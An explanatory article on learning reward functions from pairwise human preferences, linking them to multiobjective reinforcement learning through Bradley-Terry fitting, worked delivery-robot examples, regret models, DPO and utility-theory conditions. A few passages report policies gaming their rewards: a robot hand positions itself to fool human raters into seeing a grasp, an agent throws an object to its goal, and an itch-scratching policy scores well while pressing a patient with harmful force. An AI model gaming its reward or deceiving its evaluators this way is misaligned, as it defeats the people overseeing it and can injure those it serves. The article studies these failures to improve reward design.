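# Learning reward functions from pairwise preferences, and how preference-based problems become multiobjective ones

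## Numeric rewards, comparisons and several objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action the agent can take in each situation, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead compares two sequences of events and says which is better, and the agent learns how to act from many such comparisons. Multiobjective reinforcement learning, a related field, uses several numeric rewards at each step, one for each objective. Under certain conditions, a preference-based problem becomes a multiobjective one, and methods for one can then be used for the other.

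For example, the designer of a robot that carries parcels through a busy town might watch recordings of two runs. In one, the robot bumps into a pedestrian and delivers on time. In the other, it waits for the crowd to pass and delivers late. She can tell at once that the late run was better, but not how many late parcels are as bad as one bump. To write a conventional reward function, she would have to set that number before training starts.

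### The problem with numeric rewards

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, described here roughly as in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). It has a set of states (each specifying where the robot is, what it carries and who stands in the way), a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function gives a number for each state and action, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

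A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one. A robot that follows a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to its end. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Crowds are unpredictable, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different days. A policy's value is its expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by the probabilities of their trajectories. Solving the problem means finding a policy with the highest value.

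Suppose only three events on the robot's rounds carry a reward: a punctual delivery, worth *p*, a late one, worth *l*, and a bump, worth *b*. With γ = 0.9, a run with a bump at the third step and a punctual delivery at the fifth has the return 0.81*b* + 0.66*p*. A run with only a late delivery at the eighth step has the return 0.48*l*. If the designer judges runs by their return, her preference for the late run gives only one inequality between the unknown rewards, 0.48*l* > 0.81*b* + 0.66*p*.

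Policies allow the same bookkeeping. Take all the steps *t* of a trajectory at which some event happens, counting from zero, and add up γᵗ over them; the average of this sum over the trajectories of a policy is the expected discounted count of the event under that policy. If a policy leads to a bump at the third step in one run out of five, and to no other bumps, its expected discounted count of bumps is 0.2 × 0.81, or about 0.16. The value of the policy is then

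value = *p* × (count of punctual deliveries) + *l* × (count of late deliveries) + *b* × (count of bumps).

*From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) builds on this identity, which is useful because it separates the counts from the rewards. The counts depend on the robot and the town, so an engineer can estimate them in a simulator before choosing any of the three rewards, which depend only on the designer. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does something similar with measured quantities instead of events. It describes a trajectory by a short list of totals, such as the share of a population in critical condition summed over the course of an epidemic.

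### Why the numbers are hard to write

Success in many tasks is hard to define formally, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, and even a correct signal may come too rarely for an agent to learn from it. A robot rewarded only on delivery may wander for a long time before it receives any reward. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually goes with success, such as moving toward the address, but the agent may then collect these without delivering anything. A single number also has to balance conflicting aims. *RDA* (2026), which presents a system for automatic reward design, mentions that an agent rewarded mostly for getting an object to its goal may learn to throw it there.

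Published reward functions for autonomous driving are a well-documented example of badly chosen numeric rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten publications closely and were able to calculate the returns of a few simple imagined drives for nine of them. In one drive, the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in another it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return.

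Knox and colleagues then added a third drive, which reaches the destination safely, and calculated for each reward function how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. A reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −10 for crashing, to take an invented example, breaks even at one crash for every safe arrival. Under that reward a car that crashes on 40 percent of its trips ought to go out and drive. None of the nine break-even points demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest of them still favoured driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

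One practical reason to keep the penalty for crashes mild is that an agent that drives badly at first, and is penalised heavily for it, may learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues accept this difficulty but would deal with it in training, for example with a penalty that starts small and grows to its proper size as the driving improves. That seems right, because how to teach an agent is a separate matter from what one wants it to do, and a reward function that mixes the two no longer specifies either. Such mixing is common, though. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had chosen a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably.

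Language models can now write reward functions, but these can still fail to capture what was intended. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a language model an extremely detailed description of the reward they had in mind, and the result was often no closer to the target than a reward written without such a description. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model proposes a reward, trains a policy on it and revises the reward based on what the policy does. One resulting policy, for scratching a simulated patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

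One comparison between two drives was enough to reveal the flaw in the driving rewards, without anyone having to know the right penalty for a crash.

### Comparisons in place of rewards

A preference-based Markov decision process keeps the states, actions and probabilities but replaces the reward function with a preference relation over trajectories. The notation τ ≿ τ′ means that the person considers trajectory τ at least as good as trajectory τ′. The person strictly prefers τ if τ ≿ τ′ holds and τ′ ≿ τ does not, and is indifferent if both hold. Weng gives medicine as a field that needs such a model, since one numeric scale may be unable to cover both a patient's well-being and a patient's death. In practice, a learner never has the entire relation and can only ask the person questions. The answers may contain mistakes, which most methods account for with the Bradley-Terry model, where the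 probability of an answer depends on the difference in utility between the two trajectories.

A ranking of trajectories is not always enough to choose between policies, because a policy can produce different trajectories by chance. Suppose one policy always delivers late, while another delivers on time on six days out of ten and injures somebody on the other four. The designer ranks a punctual run above a late one and a late one above an injury. Her ranking does not determine which policy is better, because that depends on how much worse an injury is than a late parcel, and a ranking gives only the order of outcomes.

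Some methods favour the policy that is more likely to produce the better trajectory. Under this rule, the dangerous policy wins six to four, however bad the injury. Weng notes that the rule can also produce cycles, in which policy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The other approach is to assume that the person's preferences come from an unstated reward function, recover as much of it as the answers allow, and compare policies by expected return as before.

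The appeal of learning from comparisons depends on their being easier to give than numbers. Knox and colleagues say that people find it difficult to score trajectories consistently, and that judging one better than another is "sometimes easy". *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats the greater ease of comparisons as a widely shared assumption. Work on scoring items, as in recommendation systems, gives some reason to doubt it. According to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), ratings such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can be cheaper and easier to give, while comparisons are better for ordering a few close contenders. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) also lists higher effort as a drawback of comparisons and recommends asking for both. However, giving a whole run a thumbs-up is very different from choosing a numeric penalty for a bump, which a hand-written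 reward function requires. The case for comparisons is therefore stronger against hand-written rewards than against simple ratings.

A reward function learned from comparisons can also reflect people's mistakes about what they see. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which people chose between pairs of video clips to teach a robot hand to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The experimenters solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

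### Several rewards at once

In a multiobjective Markov decision process each step brings a vector of rewards, with one entry for each objective. Returns and values become vectors as well, by the same sums as before, entry by entry. For the delivery robot, let the two objectives be punctual deliveries and trips without a bump, and let the value of a policy consist of its expected discounted counts of these two events over a long period of service. The numbers for four policies might be these:

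| Policy | Punctual deliveries | Trips without a bump | On the Pareto front? | Has the highest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | yes | if punctuality has at least half the weight |
| Cautious | 2 | 9 | yes | if punctuality has at most half the weight |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 | yes | never |
| Erratic | 4 | 3 | no | never |

One vector Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as high in every entry and higher in at least one. Moderate dominates Erratic, so nobody who wants more of both objectives has a reason to choose Erratic. Neither Fast nor Moderate dominates the other, since each is ahead on one objective. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, here Fast, Cautious and Moderate. An ordinary Markov decision process always has at least one best policy, but a multiobjective one may have only a Pareto front, and choosing a policy from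 that front requires further information about priorities.

A scalarization function supplies that information by turning the vector into one number. The most common kind, linear scalarization, gives each objective a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and selects the policy with the highest weighted sum. The weights can be applied directly to the reward at each step, because the expected value of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected values. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process that standard methods can solve.

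The last column of the table shows the drawback of this convenience. With weight *w* on punctuality, Fast scores 1 + 9*w*, Cautious scores 9 − 7*w*, and Moderate scores 5 whatever the weight. At every *w* either Fast or Cautious scores at least 5.5, so no choice of weights ever selects Moderate. An owner who has to keep both customers and pedestrians content might still want Moderate, and would then need a nonlinear scalarization. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point with a mining company that wants some of each of two minerals. Tossing a fair coin to choose between Fast and Cautious is a partial solution. It gives an average of 6 punctual deliveries and 5 trips without a bump, which dominates Moderate, but the robot then never behaves moderately.

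Often nobody can fix the weights in advance. Roijers and colleagues give the example of public transport planners who have to weigh travel time against pollution. If the price of pollution credits changes from day to day, it can be useful to compute beforehand a set of policies that contains a best one for every price. If a more efficient train line would spoil a beautiful view, the planners may have no price to use, but they may still be able to choose once they see the alternatives. Researchers ask people to compare trajectories for a similar reason, since weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing between actual options.

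In *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) object to adjusting the weights until the behaviour looks acceptable, a common practice among the driving researchers. It leaves most weightings untried and lets engineers make a decision that belongs to others. They add that separate objectives make mistakes easier to understand. If a robot with a single reward breaks a vase, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. A robot with several objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5 percent, and the owner could then judge whether that trade-off was sensible.

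### From objectives to comparisons and back

With vector rewards, each trajectory has a vector return, so trajectories can be compared directly. Pareto dominance ranks some pairs, and a scalarization function compares every pair. Converting comparisons into vector rewards requires certain conditions. Weng's conversion assumes that the person's utility for a trajectory is a discounted sum of rewards, that each reward takes one of a limited number of unknown values, and that the person judges policies by expected return. It also requires knowing either which of the unknown values are larger or how the person ranks a suitable set of trajectories. The objectives then come from the expected discounted counts of those values.

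Weng assumes that a person has a single reward function, and uses a vector only because the learner does not know the function's numeric values. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, instead assume that a person has several utilities that are not derived from a single number. Someone who cares about both speed and safety in a car, for instance, may answer that two trajectories are incomparable. They classify the field by type of feedback and number of objectives. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses numeric rewards for one objective, and multiobjective reinforcement learning uses them for several. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses human feedback for one objective, and their proposal covers the remaining case, human feedback for several. Further answers can keep narrowing down a single unknown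 reward function, but if the objectives represent a conflict in what the person wants, that conflict may remain after the last answer.

Preference-based and multiobjective reinforcement learning developed in parallel. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the preference-based field to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. One worked on swarms of robots, where an expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate the right behaviour but can rank what the robots do. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) then selected the demonstrations to be ranked, so that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems. The other group produced *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, and then a formal framework in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012). Meanwhile, Roijers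 and colleagues organised the scattered work on several objectives, and Weng connected the two fields. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) extended reward learning from comparisons to neural networks, using 5,000 answers that took about five hours of human work. This approach, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became part of the training of large language models. More recent work, such as *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and the proposal by Drago and colleagues, learns several objectives directly from comparisons.

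## Fitting a reward function to pairwise comparisons

Training a robot on a few hundred answers of the form "this run was better than that one" requires converting them into a reward for each step. The standard method treats the answers as noisy evidence about an unknown reward function and looks for the function that makes them most probable. A policy then trains on that function as if a designer had written it. As the policy improves, it produces runs that nobody has judged, so people usually keep comparing new runs while it learns.

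### The procedure

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, by Christiano and colleagues, put the procedure into the form that most later work has kept:

1. The current policy acts for a while, and the learner cuts short segments out of the resulting trajectories.
2. A person watches two segments and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them.
3. The learner fits a reward function to all the answers collected so far.
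4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the fitted reward as possible.
5. The improved policy supplies new segments for the next questions.

Step 3 needs an assumption about how answers depend on rewards, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards along segment A. Then

P(A beats B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

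The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. Two segments with equal sums are equally likely to be preferred. A segment whose sum is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one whose sum is higher by 5 has a chance of more than 99 percent. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with players in place of segments.

For each answer, let *y* be 1 if the person chose the first segment and 0 if she chose the second, and let *p* be the model's probability that she would choose the first. The log-likelihood of all the answers is

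L = Σ [ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ],

and the learner adjusts the reward function to make L as high as possible. (Many papers minimise −L instead and call it the cross-entropy loss.) For any parameter *w* of the reward function, the gradient is

∂L/∂*w* = Σ (*y* − *p*) × (∂R(first)/∂*w* − ∂R(second)/∂*w*).

When the model gave the answer a high probability, *y* is close to *p* and the parameters change little, but an answer it gave a low probability changes them a lot. If the reward is a weighted sum of event counts, the second bracket is the difference between the two segments' counts.

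### A worked example

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot compares pairs drawn from three segments, judging each pair several times. The reward is *d* for each delivery minus *c* for each bump.

| Segment | Deliveries | Bumps | Fitted summed reward | Exponential of that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3.58 | 36 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.20 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1.79 | 6 |

B has one more bump than A, so R(A) − R(B) = *c*. The designer prefers A in 8 of 10 answers, and the model reproduces that proportion when *c* equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(8/2) = ln 4, or 1.39. B has one more delivery and one more bump than C, so R(B) − R(C) = *d* − *c*. She prefers B in 6 of 10 answers, so *d* − *c* = ln(6/4), or 0.41. Adding the two results gives *d* = ln 6, or 1.79. She has never compared A with C, but the model predicts that she would prefer A with probability 36/(36 + 6), or 86 percent.

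A computer would reach the same values by following the gradient. With both parameters at zero, the model predicts that each option in a pair will be chosen half the time. The gradient is then 1 for *d* and 2 for *c*, so the first step raises both, with a larger increase in *c*, the penalty for a bump.

With only ten answers per pair, these estimates are imprecise. The standard error is about 0.8 for the bump penalty and 1.0 for the value of a delivery, and halving these errors takes four times as many answers.

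The prediction for A and C can also expose a poor fit, because the model requires the log-odds of choosing A over C to equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If the designer chose A over C in only 7 of 10 answers, no values of *c* and *d* would match all three proportions. The best fit has a cost of 1.03 and a value of 1.17. It predicts 74 percent for A over B, 54 percent for B over C and 76 percent for A over C, while her answers gave 80, 60 and 70 percent.

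The fit depends on her answers being a little inconsistent. If she had chosen A over B every time, L would keep rising as *c* grew and never reach a maximum. Perfectly consistent answers reveal only an order, in this case that a bump lowers the reward and a delivery more than makes up for it. For noiseless answers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry fit with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints.

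### What each choice costs

**Segment length.** Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Very short clips saved little time because people first had to work out what was going on, so the team chose the shortest length beyond which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

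The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties. The usual fix sets *y* to one half, which moves the two summed rewards closer together. Ties treated this way still help the fit as long as they are not too common. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that a person could not compare, which is convenient but discards any sign that the person has conflicting aims.

**Linear or neural rewards.** A weighted sum of hand-chosen features has few parameters, and its log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum. But the fit cannot give weight to anything the features leave out. A neural network can work directly from the pixels of a game, but it needs more comparisons and may overfit. Christiano and colleagues averaged several networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons. They also held out part of the data and tuned the penalty on large weights until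 the held-out loss was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss.

**Careless answers.** The plain model gives almost no probability to a mistake on an obvious pair, so a single mistake can distort the whole fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. In the delivery example, this assumption raises the penalty for a bump from ln 4 to ln 5 (1.61) and the value of a delivery to 2.06. The prediction for A and C falls only from 86 to 85 percent.

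Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training is simpler than collecting them throughout, but it can fail badly. In the game Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward network had learned only part of the reward from the early clips. Christiano and colleagues instead collected comparisons throughout training. They chose pairs of clips on which their reward networks disagreed, although in some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

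An algorithm can keep collecting comparisons without learning what it needs to know. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe a case with one good response and two bad ones. An existing algorithm favours the two bad responses because it is unsure how they compare with the good one. It then draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy, so it mostly compares the bad responses with each other and learns nothing about how they compare with the good one. Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current policy and the other from the previous one.

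### Results from 2017 onwards

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the learner and used for scoring. On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a two-legged or four-legged body run, 700 answers were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 answers generated by a computer from the true reward, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one, probably because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes learning easier. On most tasks, human answers were 50% to 100% as efficient as the computer's. They were better on one task, where the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

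Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were more mixed. With computer-generated answers, the learner came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human answers, it failed to finish the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it did better with human answers than with the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress toward overtaking a car, and an agent rarely overtakes one by chance.

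The procedure is most useful where no reward function exists. The team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 answers, given in less than an hour. For an Atari game, they estimated that human labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing about $25, so further savings in human time would have made little difference to the total.

Later work addressed some weaknesses of pairwise comparisons. An agent learns little from comparisons until it does something worth comparing, which is a problem in games where success requires long exploration. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) started from human demonstrations and then improved on them with a reward learned from comparisons. This worked on exploration-heavy games such as Montezuma's Revenge. A single comparison also carries little information. Bıyık's remedies in *Learning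 Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) include rankings, choices of the best among many options, answers that also indicate how much better one option is, and questions selected for the information they should yield.

By 2026, a machine could give the answers instead of a person. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on its task. It fitted the reward with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. For the delivery segments, the ranking A, B, C has probability 36/51 × 9/15, or 42 percent. In each of three tasks, at least one ranking length matched or beat the methods based on pairs, and the best setting reached a mean success rate of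 86 percent. The advantage is partly practical, since a model can rank five images in one query and does not get tired. A person may find a full ranking hard when the differences are subtle.

### Whether people add up rewards

The model so far assumes that people judge a segment by the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a segment starts and where it leaves the agent. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a door five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps toward the door, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so this model predicts that people will choose each equally often, although nearly everyone would prefer the first.

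Their alternative uses regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. If actions have certain outcomes, then

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)).

The segment toward the door ends three steps away and has regret −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other ends seven steps away and has regret −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic function gives the first segment a 98 percent chance of being preferred. If outcomes are uncertain, regret is instead the sum of the expected return lost with each action, so a lottery ticket counts as a bad purchase even if it wins.

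To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online and had them watch a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50. Ordinary road cost 1 dollar per step and brick cost 2, with small gains for coins and losses for roadblocks. Subjects first learned these amounts by driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 subjects.

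The regret model predicted held-out answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. Both models' losses were fairly close to that of a coin toss, so individual answers remained hard to predict. There was also more direct evidence for the regret model: among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

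When Knox and colleagues split the data into sets of roughly 20 to 90 answers, rewards fitted with the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than those fitted with the summed-reward model. With larger sets, both models always led to one. These results include a second batch of pairs that the researchers gathered specifically to improve the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced policies worse than random driving.

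This is good evidence that summed reward leaves something out, but it comes from one small grid whose rewards the subjects had just learned. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in fields they do not know well. Fitting the model takes a lot of computation, because V depends on the reward function that the learner is trying to find. Knox and colleagues approximate V by storing a collection of policies and the discounted feature totals expected from each, much like the expected event counts of the delivery robot. For any candidate weights, they estimate V from the policy in the collection that does best under those weights.

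*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and designing the interface they answer in so that their answers follow whichever preference model the learner uses, instead of changing the model to fit their answers.

### When the logistic curve is wrong

A link function turns a difference in reward into a probability. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that choosing the logistic link function means assuming that a person perceives the true difference plus random noise, and that this noise follows a logistic distribution with a fixed spread. Human error may not follow that distribution.

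Suppose instead that the designer's chance of preferring a segment rises linearly with the difference in reward. Her 80 percent and 60 percent are 30 and 10 points above an even split, so a bump lowers the reward by 30 units and a delivery raises it by 40. A bump then offsets 0.75 deliveries, compared with 0.77 under the logistic link. A route that gains 0.76 deliveries for every extra bump would be worth taking under the linear link but not under the logistic one. More lopsided answers widen the gap. If A had beaten B in 99 percent of answers, with B still beating C in 60 percent, a bump would offset 0.83 deliveries under the linear link and 0.92 under the logistic one.

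Collecting more answers does not solve this problem, because both links can fit the observed proportions perfectly. Wang, Liu and Jin prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that even when the learner knows the link is one of two candidates, comparisons of single trajectories may not be enough to determine the best policy.

Picking the policy that wins the most comparisons needs no link function, but this rule favoured the dangerous delivery policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) points out that it can fail even when every answer follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For example, if one policy always earns a return of 1 and another earns 10 in three runs out of ten and nothing in the rest, the second has three times the expected return but wins only 49 percent of comparisons. This happens because the logistic curve flattens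 out, so a very large difference in return counts for little more than a moderately large one. The paper proposes using the logistic function only to model the answers, and optimising the reward difference recovered from them.

Zhang and Ying's 2026 method, *Sign-SZPO*, needs neither a reward model nor the link's formula. It makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, runs the old and new versions, and collects judgments of which did better. It takes a majority vote over many such comparisons, then moves the parameters in the direction of the change if the new version won and in the opposite direction if it lost. The link must still increase with the difference in reward, be symmetric between the two sides, and be smooth with a positive slope at zero.

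Wang and colleagues' proof seems to rule this out, but Zhang and Ying avoid the problem by having the person compare batches of trajectories by their average return. In the example above, comparing single runs favors the worse policy by 51 to 49. With batches of ten, the riskier policy's average return is usually well above 1, and it wins 81 percent of the time. Some policies are still too close to tell apart, but the smallest detectable gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the batch size.

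This shifts the difficulty to the person, who now has to average many runs in her head. Zhang and Ying prefer small batches because people may do this badly. They also guarantee only that their method reaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best one. In their experiments, a computer generated the answers, some of them with a linear link function, and the method could outperform algorithms that assumed the Bradley-Terry model.

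### How many answers it takes

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning from comparisons does not need far more data than learning from rewards. This holds even though a comparison carries less information than a reward, since the comparison can be worked out from the rewards but not the other way round.

They place an interface between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks the reward functions still consistent with earlier answers. If these give the trajectory nearly the same reward, the interface returns a number without asking the person anything. Otherwise it has the person compare the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory many times and converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, as 8 wins out of 10 became ln 4. The algorithm needs no more runs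 than it would with true rewards. The number of questions depends on the complexity of the reward function and the accuracy required, and does not grow with the number of runs.

The proof has four main conditions:

- The true reward function belongs to the family of functions that the learner considers.
- The reinforcement learning algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards.
- The learner knows the link function.
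- The slope of the link never falls below some positive number α.

The last condition can mean asking many questions, because the bound on their number grows with 1/α². The logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 at zero but only 0.0066 where two returns differ by 5, which multiplies the bound by about 1,400. When the gap between returns is large, nearly every answer is the same, and a few hundred identical answers are not enough to determine its size. In the extreme case of a perfectly consistent person, the link is a step function, and Wang and colleagues show that her answers may never determine the best policy.

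*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, 2026) studies problems with a single step, where the learner repeatedly chooses two options and sees which one wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons are as statistically efficient as direct rewards, without the usual penalty for the flat parts of the curve. *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with many steps and feedback on whole trajectories. The learner's total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. For a standard class of problems, this is close to the best possible with numeric rewards, apart from factors that depend on the length of a run and on the particular problem, including how flat the link is.

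These theorems establish that the comparison format is not in itself a serious obstacle. However, they deal only with the number of questions, not the time or effort each one takes. They also assume that answers follow the model, which the delivery-van study gives some reason to doubt.

### Comparisons in language models

Training a language model this way starts with people comparing two responses to the same prompt. The usual pipeline fits a reward model to these comparisons and then trains the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* mentions a 2024 result that this procedure follows from either the summed-reward model or the regret model, so the dispute between the two matters less for language models.

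Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. For any reward function *r*, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the original model's probability of each response by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solved for the reward, this gives

*r* = β log(new probability / original probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

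The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The language model's probabilities can then replace the reward in the log-likelihood, and gradient steps on the comparisons train the language model directly. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, and the predicted probability that a human would choose the preferred response is 53 percent. As in any Bradley-Terry fit, pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate.

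In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as the usual pipeline on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, so a wrong link function now affects the policy directly. Zhang and Ying add that the formula for the best policy holds only for problems with a single step or deterministic transitions. Language models fit this condition better than a robot in a crowd, where people move unpredictably.

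Google's documents show that it still uses comparisons to train its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data, along with instruction-tuning data and reinforcement learning data, as material for post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on large amounts of text and other media. Google (2026) lists the same three kinds in a summary of Gemini's training data. The company also sells the technique to its customers. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a customer can supply prompts with two responses each, one preferred and one not, and the tuned model becomes more likely to produce the preferred kind. Google Cloud recommends this for subjective preferences that are hard to capture with labels or example responses alone.

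## When one reward function can express a person's preferences

Maximum likelihood finds a best-fitting reward function for almost any set of answers, even when no reward function can express what the person wants. The policy still trains on that function. More answers would not correct this error, because it comes from assuming that a reward function can express the person's preferences.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numeric signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's dogmas. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) work out exactly when it is true. Both start from four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern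 used in the 1940s to derive expected utility, and add a condition on time.

### The conditions

The von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions concern lotteries over trajectories. A policy in a town where outcomes are uncertain amounts to such a lottery, since it gives each possible trajectory a probability. Below, *p*A + (1 − *p*)C means a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise.

| Condition | What it requires | A question that tests it | A case that breaks it |
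|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A | Can she always rank two options or call them equally good? | She cannot weigh a just outcome against a merciful one |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Having put A above B and B above C, does she put A above C? | She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, some *p* makes *p*A + (1 − *p*)C exactly as good as B | Would she accept some tiny risk of an injury to make a late delivery punctual? | No risk of injury is small enough |
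| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≿ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for *p* above 0 | Does her choice stay the same if a coin toss may replace it with C? | She sets a limit on the average number of bumps |
| Memorylessness | The same opening in front of two continuations leaves their ranking unchanged | Would knowing what the robot did earlier change her ranking of what it could do next? | A second spare battery is worthless once the robot has one |

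Incomplete preferences and intransitive preferences each need their own methods. Anyone who gives safety strict priority violates continuity, because they consider any risk of injury, even one in a billion, worse than a late delivery. No level of risk would make a risky punctual delivery and a safe late one equally good to them. Few designers hold this view about a delivery robot, since every trip carries some risk and they would have to keep the robot in its depot. Bowling and colleagues mention that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953, which extended the theory to utilities with several dimensions.

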